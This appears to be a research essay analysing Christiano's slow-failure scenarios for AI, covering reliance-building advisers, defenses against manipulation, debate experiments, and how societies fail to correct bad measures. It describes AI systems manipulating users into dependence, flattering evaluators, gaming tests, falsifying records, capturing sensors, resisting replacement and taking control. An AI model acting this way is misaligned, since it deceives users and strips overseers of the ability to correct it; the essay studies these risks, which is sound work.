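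In his numerical example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts 95 percent as much as the one before. If the person starts with no reliance, one reliance-building message lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1 at first and then raises it by 0.01 in each later round, before discounting. After discounting, the later gains from a message sent in the first round total about 0.097 in a 15-round conversation, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 in a 16-round conversation, which is more. The adviser's best strategy is to be as helpful as possible in the shorter conversation and to start building reliance in the longer one, although its reward is calculated the same way in both.

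If the conversation never ends, Oberman's formula also gives the level of reliance at which further investment stops paying.

| Weight of each round relative to the one before | Reliance at which the adviser stops building it |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | It never starts |
| 0.95 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 99% |

In the example, a person acting alone would always do a hard but valuable task, and the adviser recommends an easier one. At 47 percent reliance, the person does the easy task 47 percent of the time.

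Oberman uses the model to compare safeguards. Checking messages one by one finds nothing, because no single message can change behavior by more than the person's current reliance allows. Measuring reliance when the product is launched doesn't help either, since the adviser raises it afterward. A firm limit on reliance restricts how much control the person can lose from then on, but it can't undo earlier harm. Wiping the adviser's influence at short intervals, such as every 15 rounds in the example, removes its incentive to build reliance. These two remedies also restrict good advice and erase useful memory. Oberman adds that institutions would have to enforce any limit, and the people in them use AI too.

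These results depend heavily on how quickly reliance fades. Under Oberman's formula, if reliance in the example faded by 10 percent or more each round, building it would never be worthwhile for the adviser, however much weight the adviser gave to the future. If it faded by 1 percent, building reliance could still be worthwhile, but a person who started with none could never go above 50 percent and so could not reach the two highest levels in the table. Nobody has measured this rate for chatbots. The Norwegian result is mildly encouraging if doctors there did recover after losing the AI, but they had months without it, and most people get no such break from the assistants on their phones.

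The adviser also has to plan for approval in later rounds. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained over longer conversations didn't become significantly more manipulative, so it is unclear how readily current training methods produce this kind of planning. A company could still select for it by keeping whichever version of a product people come back to most.

Oberman's model leaves out the main benefit of advice. In the model, a person either follows the adviser's recommendation or does what they would have done anyway. A real driver might hear the recommended turn, infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route that is better than both. Oberman calls this a second channel from the message to behavior and excludes it. The model therefore shows how advice could take over someone's decisions, but can't show whether it makes people reason better or worse. Oberman also excludes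 loss of skill from disuse, which would make people worse off and which neither safeguard would prevent.

### The case that AI makes people reason better

A commenter on the original essay expected people to avoid the slow failure by default, because people with capable AI systems would naturally use them to improve their own reasoning. The commenter wrote that Christiano's story seemed to assume human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, and added that Christiano had long been working on ways to improve it with AI.

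A voter has no time to read a 900-page bill, but an AI system can tell her which parts affect her, what the bill's critics get wrong and which of its sponsor's earlier promises came true. A journalist could use AI to check every figure in a police report against hospital records and insurance claims, work that took Zimring a whole book for New York. The institutions in Christiano's story escape correction largely because the facts are too numerous and complicated for people to follow, but AI is good at following such facts. People would also pay for this help, so companies have a reason to provide it.

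In medicine, AI has already improved some kinds of judgement. Sánchez describes a Swedish mammography trial with almost 106,000 participants, in which doctors with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for pairs of doctors without it. The doctors with AI support correctly cleared the same share of healthy women and read 44 percent fewer scans. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

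The results are less encouraging for open-ended reasoning, where a doctor has to diagnose a patient from a written case. Sánchez found only one randomized trial of this. GPT‑4 alone scored 92 percent, but doctors with access to it scored 76, barely above the 74 scored by doctors without it. That two-point difference could easily be chance.

One trial with an old model is weak evidence, and doctors may since have learned to use such systems well. But it shows that a capable assistant doesn't automatically make its user more capable. The doctors in this trial deferred to the AI too little, and those misled by wrong advice deferred too much, so people need to know when to trust AI if they are to get its benefits without the harm. Sánchez suggests that doctors form their own view first, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. This should help, but it takes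 time, and people who skip it may gain a competitive advantage.

Another commenter thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse problems such as systems that manipulate users into clicking. Someone replied that this works only if people can check the AI's proposed solutions, in which case supervising AI would be fairly easy anyway. The optimists could still be right, but they are assuming that people can do this checking. AI can strengthen human reasoning where people can recognize a good answer when they see it, as a doctor can when the AI marks an adenoma she had overlooked.

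### A defender with equally good AI

People might also use AI to protect themselves from manipulation. Christiano and Wei Dai discussed this at length in 2021 in the comments under Christiano's second story of slow failure. Dai asked what would prevent people from going collectively insane as nations, political factions and individuals aimed AI-powered propaganda at each other. Christiano answered that the AI in the story is still aligned well enough to defend people, so most of them never encounter the dangerous material.

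Christiano imagined several layers of defense. People would ignore messages from strangers, as many already do. Attackers usually couldn't force anyone to look at information, just as they usually can't shoot people in the street. Automated systems would read most messages first and explain what effect the sender intended. Senders would also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so they could be penalized for an attack even if the defense detected it only afterward. Christiano thought that filtering messages was the smaller part of this defense.

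Christiano's main argument is that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose an attacker has an AI system write a thousand messages and predict which one is most likely to make Christiano do something for reasons he wouldn't endorse. A defender with an equally good system can run the same prediction on the message that arrives, then block it, add a warning or report the sender.

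Christiano worked this out for a simple case, in which an AI system estimates what he would conclude after careful thought, using what he actually says as evidence. If an attacker's message would raise his opinion of a policy by 10 points regardless of the policy's merits, the system can predict this effect and subtract it. As long as the system has all the information the attacker has, the attacker can't push its estimate in a direction the attacker can predict.

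This protects the average estimate, but not always the decision. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, an attacker who chooses which facts anyone investigates could still steer a careful defender's decisions, unless the defender investigates independently.

Christiano thought defending against manipulation might be too hard for civilization, although it didn't seem particularly hard in principle. He compared it to computer security, where good defenses exist but many people don't use them. He expected the people who are easiest to manipulate to lose their influence over the future for a while, even if states continued to look after them. So even a fairly successful defense could leave a smaller part of humanity shaping the future.

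The argument also requires a defender that acts in the user's interest. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano writes that attempts to suppress harmful systems depend on understanding more than those systems do. Once the systems are more sophisticated than people, the defense must also be automated, which subjects it to the same training pressures. A message filter that a company trains on users' ratings might learn to block whatever annoys them and let flattery through. It would be able to recognize manipulation, but its training would not reward it for reporting the kind that people enjoy.

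### Arguments that nobody can check

Dai's main objection concerned questions where nobody can identify the error. An attacker might tell an AI system to talk to Christiano over a long period, in the attacker's name, so that he comes to believe in some ideology and spreads it to his friends. The conversation would look like an ordinary discussion of what is right. It might lead him to a false philosophical conclusion, and neither he nor his own AI system could find the mistake, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy.

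Suppose the attacker thinks of several natural things to say and always picks the one that most helps the ideology. Christiano suggested that after a few messages, the defender would notice that the errors were all in the same direction.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. If the attacker always chooses the most persuasive of ten ordinary remarks, and persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the chosen remarks average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. One such remark doesn't prove manipulation, because about 6 percent of honest remarks are at least that persuasive. But four honest remarks in a row would average that high or higher in only about one in a thousand conversations, so the defender would soon have good reason for suspicion.

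The calculation assumes that the defender knows what honest remarks would look like. If the ideology is correct, honest people who know more than the defender would also keep saying things that support it. Christiano acknowledged that the defender, who sees only the remark that arrives and not the others the attacker could have sent, may be unable to tell whether an argument is persuasive because it is right or because the attacker chose it to persuade. He thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and the defender doesn't, or when people want their AI to defer to a discussion among humans. Moral questions often fit that description, since most people work out what they value partly by listening to others.

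Dai also worried about the defenses themselves. A filter might learn what an uncompromised Wei Dai would say and treat anything else as suspect. If Dai then changed his mind in a direction the filter hadn't predicted, his own AI system might warn him that telling Christiano would increase his risk of being blocked. Many people would keep quiet, and moral progress would then depend more on what the filters let through than on what people think.

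In a society that had long accepted slavery, such a filter's model of reasonable opinion would come from people who saw nothing wrong with it, so an abolitionist's sudden, passionate conversion would look much like the result of an attack. Dai thought a bad model could also lead to lock-in, after which a mistake can no longer be corrected. People would have no way to tell whether someone proposing a better model was trying to help or attacking them.

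Christiano preferred to judge messages by their effects rather than by whether the sender had been compromised, but agreed that for this kind of attack his proposal would look a lot like Dai's. He also thought the problem mostly lay outside his story, which covers a short period of very fast change. He hoped people could put off their hardest moral questions until that period was over, so that only attacks threatening their survival would matter in the meantime. He considered it an open question whether moral discussion would stop during that time, or whether people would keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to interfere. This worried him more than whether communities could trust each other again later.

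People can't entirely put off moral questions, because they make decisions with moral consequences in the meantime. Dai gave the example of people who ask their AI to protect their current values from a volatile world, although neither they nor the AI can tell corruption from moral progress. This would settle whether their values should change, even though they meant to postpone that question.

Christiano has the stronger argument about everyday manipulation. A false statistic, a threat or a misleading sales pitch contains an error that someone can find, and a defender whose AI is as capable as the manipulator's has a reasonable chance. Dai is right that this argument doesn't extend to disputes where people don't agree on what counts as an error. Some of these disputes, such as what people owe to future generations or to machines, are among the most important for society's direction.

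### Debates, fact-checks and group discussions

Experiments with debating AI systems give some support to the idea that AI protects people from manipulation when it is as capable as the AI trying to manipulate them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers. People who judged these debates chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had only the questions. Judges chose the right answer more often when the researchers made the debating models more persuasive.

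Wen and colleagues found the opposite when a single model, trained on approval, argued for one answer. It made people worse at recognizing mistakes in a similar reading task. Much of the difference seems to come from having an equally able opponent, as it does for the prosecutor's judge. The debaters could also quote the story, and judges could see which quotations were real. That gave honest debaters an advantage they wouldn't have in a dispute about what makes a good life.

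Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared more kinds of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker AI models as judges in place of people. Judges answered more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, debate was also better than letting the judge answer alone. On other questions, including mathematics and logic, debate had mixed results against the judge answering alone. Debate apparently helps a judge who lacks facts more than one who has the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

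Fact-checking by AI has a weaker record, at least with older models. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw political headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT correctly labelled 90 percent of the false headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure about them.

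Si, Goyal and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). People who read a model's explanation of whether a claim was true were about as accurate as people who read passages from a search engine, and they were faster. But they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Showing them explanations both for and against the claim, as in a debate, reduced this overreliance, but they still did no better than people with the search results.

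Current models make far fewer factual errors than the ones in these experiments, so their verdicts would mislead people less often. But better accuracy doesn't remove the habit of relying on them, because people who rarely catch a fact-checker in a mistake have less reason to look for one. Reliance grows in the same way in Oberman's model.

AI can also help people reason with each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups in the United Kingdom discuss divisive political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI system combined the opinions into a group statement, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The revised statements gave weight to minority views, and the groups were less divided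 afterward.

This is good evidence that AI can help people understand each other, which would make honest public discourse easier. It is less clear that the system helped them find the right answer. It wrote many candidate statements, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one the group was likely to approve of most. Agreement is easier to measure than whether a group has understood the question, and nothing in the procedure would have corrected a group that agreed on something false.

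## How societies correct bad measures, and how correction fails

A bad measure does lasting damage only if people fail to replace it. Correction usually takes five steps: harm occurs, someone notices it, others accept that it is real, they agree on a better measure or rule, and someone enforces it.

The effort to protect the ozone layer went through all five. Manufacturers filled refrigerators and spray cans with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and safe to handle, and sales figures didn't include the damage CFCs did high in the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, and manufacturers disputed the warning for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. In 2018 air samples showed that somebody was making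 a banned CFC again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Public argument drove most of the correction in the middle of this sequence. It contributed less at the end, when stopping the illegal production took monitoring and government enforcement. In the 2019 story, something goes wrong at every step.

| Step | Role of public discourse | How it fails in the 2019 story |
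|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | None | Measures improve while the goals behind them suffer |
| Someone notices | Some, though inspectors can work alone | Institutions hide failures and suppress complaints |
| Others accept it | Nearly everything | Elites disagree, because people are getting richer |
| People agree on a better rule | Large, along with technical skill | Repair becomes too complex, and reformers aim at the wrong things |
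| Someone enforces it | Small | States that slow down fall behind, and automated systems resist |

Manipulation does the most damage at the third step, but people can also fail at the last two even when they talk honestly. Suppose a city finds that its automated police department neglects districts where few people report crime. Officials set a minimum number of patrols for every district, and the system meets it by patrolling those districts at four in the morning. After a few years there are thousands of such rules, and no official understands how they interact. The city therefore has a second AI system write the rules, and judges it by how few complaints about policing reach the council. This new proxy also misses people who don't complain.

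Sincere reformers can still choose the wrong remedy. Residents who feel unsafe might demand a different supplier, whose system turns out to be trained on the same figures. If the city stopped using automation, it would pay more for policing than its neighbors. A state deciding whether to slow AI development faces a harder choice, because its citizens could all agree that slowing down was right and still be unable to bear the consequences.

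### Evidence that nobody has optimized

People often notice that a measure is failing by comparing it with evidence the institution doesn't control, as Zimring did with New York's crime figures. In a 2021 discussion under Richard Ngo's essay on the risks of narrow AI, Christiano and Ngo disagreed about whether AI would leave such evidence intact.

Ngo distinguished measurements cheap enough to use in training from those that people can afford only when deciding whether to keep using a system. A company might collect a million quick ratings of an AI adviser but follow up with only a few hundred customers a year later. Another participant suggested that the slower measurements could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, because developers need them once per system instead of throughout training. Ngo thought an AI system that had never trained on the follow-ups wouldn't learn to game them, so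 people would catch a bad adviser and retire it.

Christiano expected the gap to be much smaller. Developers want systems that do well on the slow test, so they will look for training methods that produce them. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He added that if training already works for tasks lasting from a second to a month, extending it to two years is a fairly small step.

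Ngo's argument is stronger if developers use the slow test sparingly. Suppose scores on it follow a bell curve. A company that builds four versions of its adviser and keeps the one with the best follow-up results gets a score about one standard deviation above average. If training effectively picked the best of a million versions, the score would be almost five standard deviations above average, and errors in the test would matter much more. An audit can therefore stay useful for a long time if nobody trains on it, but companies that want good audit results have an obvious reason to train on it.

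People can also look for problems inside the institution. Clarke argued that this would be harder with AI, since investigators can question police officers about altered crime reports but can't easily interpret a machine learning system. Rohin Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual workers with AI shouldn't make an institution more opaque, though replacing the whole institution with one system might. Another commenter thought that even a single replacement could make an institution more opaque, because it is easier to find out why an editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

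Clarke agreed that in this story AI replaces workers more than institutions, but doubted that the institutions would keep their familiar structure. People start in junior jobs and gain responsibility as they learn, whereas an AI chief executive might copy itself into the intern's job. Competition could favor arrangements that suit AI and are harder for people to follow.

### Clarke's five mechanisms

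A society that has noticed a problem may still be unable to fix it. Clarke lists five mechanisms that could cause lock-in, most of which don't require deception.

| Mechanism | Example from Clarke | Does it need manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action problems | Police departments keep using biased prediction software because it helps them meet crime targets cheaply | No |
| Regulatory capture | Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 | No, though misleading officials can help |
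| Genuine ambiguity | People disagree about whether capitalism is good in the long run | No, though manipulation can add to it |
| Dependency and deskilling | Society couldn't give up electricity without great disruption | No |
| Opposition by AI systems | A police system gives better protection to people who don't complain | Sometimes |

A police chief might know that the software is unfair and want to drop it, but recorded crime could then rise and the chief could miss a promotion. Better public debate wouldn't remove this incentive. Shah questioned the example, since people might reasonably prefer lower crime with a biased algorithm to higher crime with biased officers. Clarke accepted the point but added that the choice could entrench the software, which would matter more once such systems were more powerful.

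Ambiguity about how well a society is doing favors the existing system, even when everyone is honest. Its defenders can point to rising life satisfaction and falling crime, while its critics may have only a vague sense that life isn't as good as it could be. Misinformation would make this worse, and Clarke notes that it could do so without convincing anyone, by scattering people's attention across so many disputes that they never act together on one.

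Dependence on AI makes it harder for people to act on their decisions. If AI systems did most legal and medical work, societies would probably close many law and medical schools to save money. The evidence that people lose skills while relying on AI is mixed, but closing schools would reduce the number of new lawyers and doctors even if existing ones kept their skills.

How AI systems could oppose reform depends on how far ahead they plan. A system that tries to minimize today's complaints would gain nothing from a long advertising campaign against complaining. It might still bribe people to keep quiet by offering them better protection, which doesn't require them to believe anything false. A more general system could divide a reform movement, undermine its leaders or cut funding for research on better AI.

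In Clarke's account, the first three mechanisms mainly delay repair, while dependency and opposition could make the failure permanent. Shah also considered these two the main reasons to expect lock-in. So manipulation could matter a great deal to whether the failure lasts, even though most of the mechanisms work without it.

### How Māori lost control of New Zealand

Clarke's closest historical precedent is the British colonization of New Zealand. Māori were the country's only inhabitants in 1769, and a century later they had lost much of their power over its future. In Clarke's account, each tribe gained from trading with the British, especially for guns, because tribes without them suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the tribes collectively lost land and influence. Early contact was mostly peaceful and made Māori richer, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840.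 Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

Historical research supports this outline, but the role of guns was more complicated. Tribes traded mostly flax and food for their muskets, and most of the fighting in the Musket Wars was over by 1840, before the largest land sales. The arms race therefore shows how competition can force every tribe to adopt a dangerous technology, but it doesn't directly explain how Māori lost most of their land.

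The treaty's ambiguity was also less honest than Clarke's account implies. According to the historian Claudia Orange's *The Treaty of Waitangi* (1987), the English text gave Britain sovereignty, but the Māori text, which nearly all the chiefs signed, gave Britain *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands. Historians disagree about whether the missionary who translated the treaty meant to mislead. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates Māori claims against the government, concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up sovereignty.

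In 1848 the British bought land from the Ngāi Tahu people of New Zealand's South Island in a purchase known as Kemp's Deed. Modern accounts usually put it at about 13.5 million acres, or a fifth of the country, for £2,000. Clarke gives the price as about NZ$225,000 in today's money and the share as over 30 percent, which seems too high. Ngāi Tahu were supposed to keep adequate land for themselves but received very little. They noticed the harm almost at once, and one of their leaders, Matiaha Tiramōrehu, complained to the government in writing in 1849. Ngāi Tahu pursued the claim for generations and obtained a partial remedy about 150 years after the sale, when the government apologized in 1998 and paid NZ$170 million in compensation.

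Other Māori tried to solve the collective action problem directly. In 1858 several North Island tribes chose a king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, partly to stop further land sales. They had recognized the danger, persuaded one another and agreed on a rule. But settlers began to outnumber Māori at about the same time, and in 1863 the British invaded the Waikato, the center of the king's support. The government then confiscated more than a million hectares in several regions, though some was later returned.

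James Belich argues in *The New Zealand Wars and the Victorian Interpretation of Racial Conflict* (1986) that Māori fought a far larger professional army much more effectively than Victorian writers admitted. The king's supporters understood what was happening to them but lacked the power to enforce their decision. Some other tribes stayed out of the war or fought for the British.

This is good evidence that people can lose control of their future despite understanding the danger, but the analogy to AI is limited because the British government and settlers wanted land and power and were willing to fight for them. Optimizing for proxies produces a similar opponent only if AI systems also seek power.

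Climate change shows how damage can last even when no one opposes repairing it. Clarke notes that power companies could produce electricity more cheaply with fossil fuels, that scientists reached a consensus on human-caused warming only in the 1990s, and that five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 lobbying to weaken European climate laws. These delays allowed carbon dioxide to build up, and its effects will persist even if every company now wants to repair them.

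Clarke's remaining precedent is the adoption of farming, which may have made people less healthy but supported larger populations. Farmers displaced many hunter-gatherers, and could no longer feed themselves by going back to hunting and gathering. In all these precedents, correction failed or came late, and Clarke suggests looking for cases where the same mechanisms didn't lead to lock-in. Ozone depletion is a good candidate, since it also involved competing states, a resistant industry and years of scientific doubt.

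### Would people let it go that far?

In his essay, Ngo doubted that the slow failure would happen. He argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm and that people often stop uses that turn out badly, though he admitted that this second tendency is less reliable. But he expected unusually strong support for preventing the slow failure, because it would be worse than anything societies had faced before.

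Ngo also doubted that competition would force institutions to hand over control. Voters pay so little attention to legislation that politicians have little need to optimize every law for votes. Large technology companies can afford to give up some profit, and governments already regulate banks, hospitals and schools to prevent much smaller harms. Even if millions of AI systems pursued simple goals, he expected them mostly to work against each other rather than jointly block reform.

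Christiano answered that his story doesn't need fiercer competition. If measurable goals become easier to pursue, the organizations that pursue them will gain resources faster than the rest. Suppose these organizations grow by 5 percent a year and others by 3 percent. If the two groups start at equal size, the faster one would hold 72 percent of their combined resources after 50 years. If AI raised the rates to 15 and 5 percent, the faster group would hold 86 percent after only 20 years.

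Ngo objected that companies also suffer for using bad measures. A company that maximizes this year's revenue may go bankrupt, and one that trains its staff to pass tests may lose to a competitor whose staff think well. Christiano replied that long-term earnings and survival are measurable too. This answers the objection for companies. Market competition would eliminate measures that are bad for the company using them, but many that are bad for everyone else would remain, because a company can survive for decades while doing harm that never appears in its accounts.

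Ngo's most serious challenge was that a police system able to hide its failures from surveys, journalists and politicians must understand a great deal about the world, so it should also be able to learn a vague goal such as keeping people safe. If it learns the wrong goal and then resists correction, Ngo argued, the problem is the familiar one of misaligned, power-seeking AI and has little to do with measurability. Christiano said he had never meant to limit the story to narrow systems. Ngo then added a note that he no longer fully endorsed this part of his essay because it had misread Christiano.

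On the AXRP podcast, Christiano said he didn't expect people to push back very hard in the cases where they fail. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose orders never seem to have any effect, and who can't find out what is happening or who is responsible. If people did resist strongly, he thought the slow drift might turn into violent conflict. His prediction of weak resistance is a guess about how people behave, and the ozone case shows that they sometimes do better.

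### Dismissing a bad helper

Robin Hanson's criticism of the 2019 story relies on people's ability to deal with helpers who don't fully serve them. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he suggested that the benefits of delegating and the losses to helpers' self-interest both grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated, so someone who delegates more still ends up better off. He added that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational helpers, and that even these helpers take only a modest amount. He therefore argued that anyone who expects AI to be radically different needs to justify that expectation.

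Principal-agent models usually assume that somebody enforces the contract. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that human institutions might not be able to enforce anything against advanced AI. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson thought the assumption was reasonable as long as AI systems are about as intelligent as people. They wrote that if contracts turned out to be unenforceable, people would promptly notice and stop using AI.

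This reply assumes the correction sequence works. Christiano gave two reasons on AXRP why it might not. First, if AI is by far the most efficient way to get work done, people have nothing comparable to replace it with. Second, by the time people are sure things are going badly, AI systems may control the machinery people would need to make a change. He imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability, with nearly everyone who does any work opposed to going back.

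The economic models are also a poor match in other ways. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively, consulted specialists and found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the helper. The models cover little of what helpers do with their earnings. If an employee buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, the standard measure of the employer's loss from hiring her would leave out the shooting.

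Carlier and Davidson still thought new models could help estimate how much wealth AI systems would accumulate. Complicated tasks that are hard to monitor would tend to increase that wealth, while competition would reduce it because people can easily copy AI systems and choose the cheapest. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is more optimistic about the existing theory and uses both the economics and the common law of agency to analyze AI agents. Legal duties can help people correct a bad agent as long as courts can enforce them, an assumption Armstrong questioned.

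Hanson's argument gives good reason to doubt that smarter helpers automatically ruin the people they serve, but it is weaker evidence about a world where people can't dismiss those helpers. His example of a twelve-year-old monarch illustrates both points, because advisers can make a young ruler richer and can also depose one. To know whether a wide gap in ability is dangerous, one would have to compare how often advisers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones.

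### Lock-in without power-seeking

A later commenter argued that none of Clarke's five mechanisms could make the failure a permanent catastrophe unless AI systems sought power or people deliberately misused them. A society might depend on AI without having to depend on badly designed AI. Social media, for instance, would be very difficult to ban but is easier to change. YouTube first designed its recommendation system to maximize clicks and later modified it to learn from users' feedback. The commenter also saw no reason why ordinary collective action problems should be much harder to solve in several centuries than now.

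Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in", and counted the catastrophic versions of his 2019 story as a form of it. He thought that without power-seeking, AI that handles only measurable goals might fail to help people improve their governments. He regarded this as a missed opportunity, comparable to a bad education system, not an existential risk.

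This concession gives readers who doubt that AI will seek power a good reason to doubt that the slow failure would be permanent. But an AI system can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. If its goal is to raise the public's reported sense of security, and people are about to replace it with a system that reports bad news, preventing the replacement helps it reach that goal. Selection can have a similar effect, because if a company tries many systems, the ones that are harder to remove are more likely to still be in use ten years later.

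The commenter's argument also leaves out some ways a society could get stuck. A bad measure could do irreversible damage before anyone corrected it, as with climate change. Institutions might stop serving people once they no longer need human labor, which is known as gradual disempowerment. Executives who profit from a bad measure could also use obedient AI to defend it. The commenter set this case aside as a problem of bad companies, not of alignment. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* groups such cases with AI takeovers under the term "misaligned coalition", meaning any group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. This grouping makes sense for a society trying to correct itself, because it faces the same resistance whether people or machines organize it.

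Correction could even encourage power-seeking. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes increasingly serious ways for AI systems to obtain undeserved rewards. A system might begin by flattering its evaluators or writing code that passes their tests but doesn't work properly. It might then falsify the records of what the code did, or take over the server so that investigators can't see what went wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems would together take control from people, who could then never lower the systems' rewards.

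When people catch and punish one of the smaller offenses, the system might learn to behave well, or it might learn to misbehave only when people can't punish it afterward. Either lesson would avoid the punishment, and Christiano didn't know which one training would favor. He put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent, and thought that if the danger was real, laboratory experiments would probably reveal it in advance. If training did teach systems to wait, a long run of successful small repairs would give people false confidence.

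In a comment, Carl Shulman doubted that society would stay long in the intermediate condition described in Part I. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to undo most of the damage or, if they had already lost the power to do so, to lose nearly all control. He could imagine one kind of lasting mixture, in which AI systems took over some countries, such as the United States and China, while others, such as Japan, kept control of their own AI and armies.

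Shulman's optimistic outcome requires people to finish the repair before they lose the ability to do so. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning. Clarke cites Christiano's earlier remark that the future might resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. If change were ten times as fast as today, 13 years would bring as much change as 130 years do now. AI could speed up the research and drafting behind a new rule, but governments would still need time to agree on it.

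## Whether the failure would happen without manipulation

The 2019 story combines manipulation with several other ways of losing control. To find out how much the failure depends on manipulation, one could imagine the same society without it, but removing manipulation could mean different things. People might speak freely and still rely on falsified crime figures, or they might have accurate figures that nobody can interpret.

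Intact communication, the assumption that people can still exchange honest information and arguments, therefore comes in grades. Each grade in the table includes the ones above it.

| Grade | What it adds | How people could still lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Open talk | People can speak freely to each other | AI systems mislead them, and they pass on what they falsely believe |
| Honest messages | No AI message deceives them | Cameras, accounts and statistics give a false picture |
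| Honest instruments | The measurements and records they rely on are accurate | The picture is accurate, but nobody can follow it |
| Understanding | People understand what they are told | Competition or force stops them from acting on what they know |

Open discussion and honest messages should be enough to prevent the failure on the manipulation reading of the 2019 story, but on the proxy reading, people could have both and still lose control.

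### The 2021 story

Christiano's second story of slow failure, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), is a good test of whether the failure needs manipulation, because it contains very little propaganda. He told Wei Dai that the AI systems in the story still protect people from AI-driven persuasion. In the story, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put each of these at around the 10th to 20th percentile and didn't offer the story as a forecast.

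The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories and shipping, design robots, advise investors and help the army plan for drone warfare. At first people understand what is happening, and many make money. Then the work becomes too complicated to judge directly. Engineers can't say why one robot design is better than another, and officers can't follow a simulated battle among billions of drones. People start to judge AI systems by their results. They know that Amazon pays its shareholders, that customers like the products and that American cities survive the war games.

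Some of these results are false. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings it never had. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy makes all communications from the city look normal.

People find these failures and fix the measures. Developers penalize AI systems for any fraud discovered later. The army checks on cities by satellite, and regulators audit the auditors. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually recognize as wrong.

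Next, regulation becomes too complicated for people to understand. Drones could steal, kidnap and extort without being traced, so AIs develop an elaborate system of surveillance and bookkeeping that holds somebody responsible for every attack. People can see that the system works, but they don't understand how. Scholars study the rules and treaties much as biologists study a complicated organism. People are healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have. They could still shut the AIs down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

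At first, AI watchdogs explain particular dangers in terms people can understand, and some of their warnings lead to real changes. Eventually, people can't tell true alarms from false ones. Auditors trained to be skeptical always report a problem they can't demonstrate, while other auditors report that everything is fine. Inspectors who take a factory apart find machinery whose purpose they can't determine.

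Finally, AI systems capture the sensors. They exploit weaknesses in the cameras' software, destroy some sensors too quickly for anyone to notice, and seize data centers to replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill people who try to intervene, and none of this appears in any report.

Christiano doubted that a real society would be this competent and unified. He also imagined stories in which society breaks down much earlier, with people shouting at each other while AI systems commit fraud everywhere and the means of correcting them collapse. Bad public discourse could therefore make the failure happen sooner, even if better discourse wouldn't prevent it.

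In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to changing extremely fast in about three years. Christiano guessed that the real transition would take between 3 and 30 years, and thought a much slower one would be far less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

### Where the story needs deceit

Throughout the 2021 story, people worry aloud, study the treaties and complain openly about losing control, but this doesn't prevent the failure.

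However, the Ponzi adviser, the colluding factory and the watchdogs all mislead people. Christiano considered the watchdogs misaligned because they scare or comfort people depending on what people ask for, and none of them honestly explains the situation. He wrote that an aligned system would explain how AI could corrupt the sensors and would recommend policies to prevent it. The story has little mass persuasion, but it would probably end differently if its AI advisers were honest and competent.

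Honest advisers would help only if people could recognize them. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 factories secretly make weapons. One auditor flags every factory and another clears every factory, so neither helps people tell which ones make weapons. A third, honest auditor catches nine of the ten weapons factories and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, for a total of about 59. Inspectors could then visit 59 factories instead of 1,000, but only if they knew which auditor to trust and could recognize a weapons factory when they saw one.

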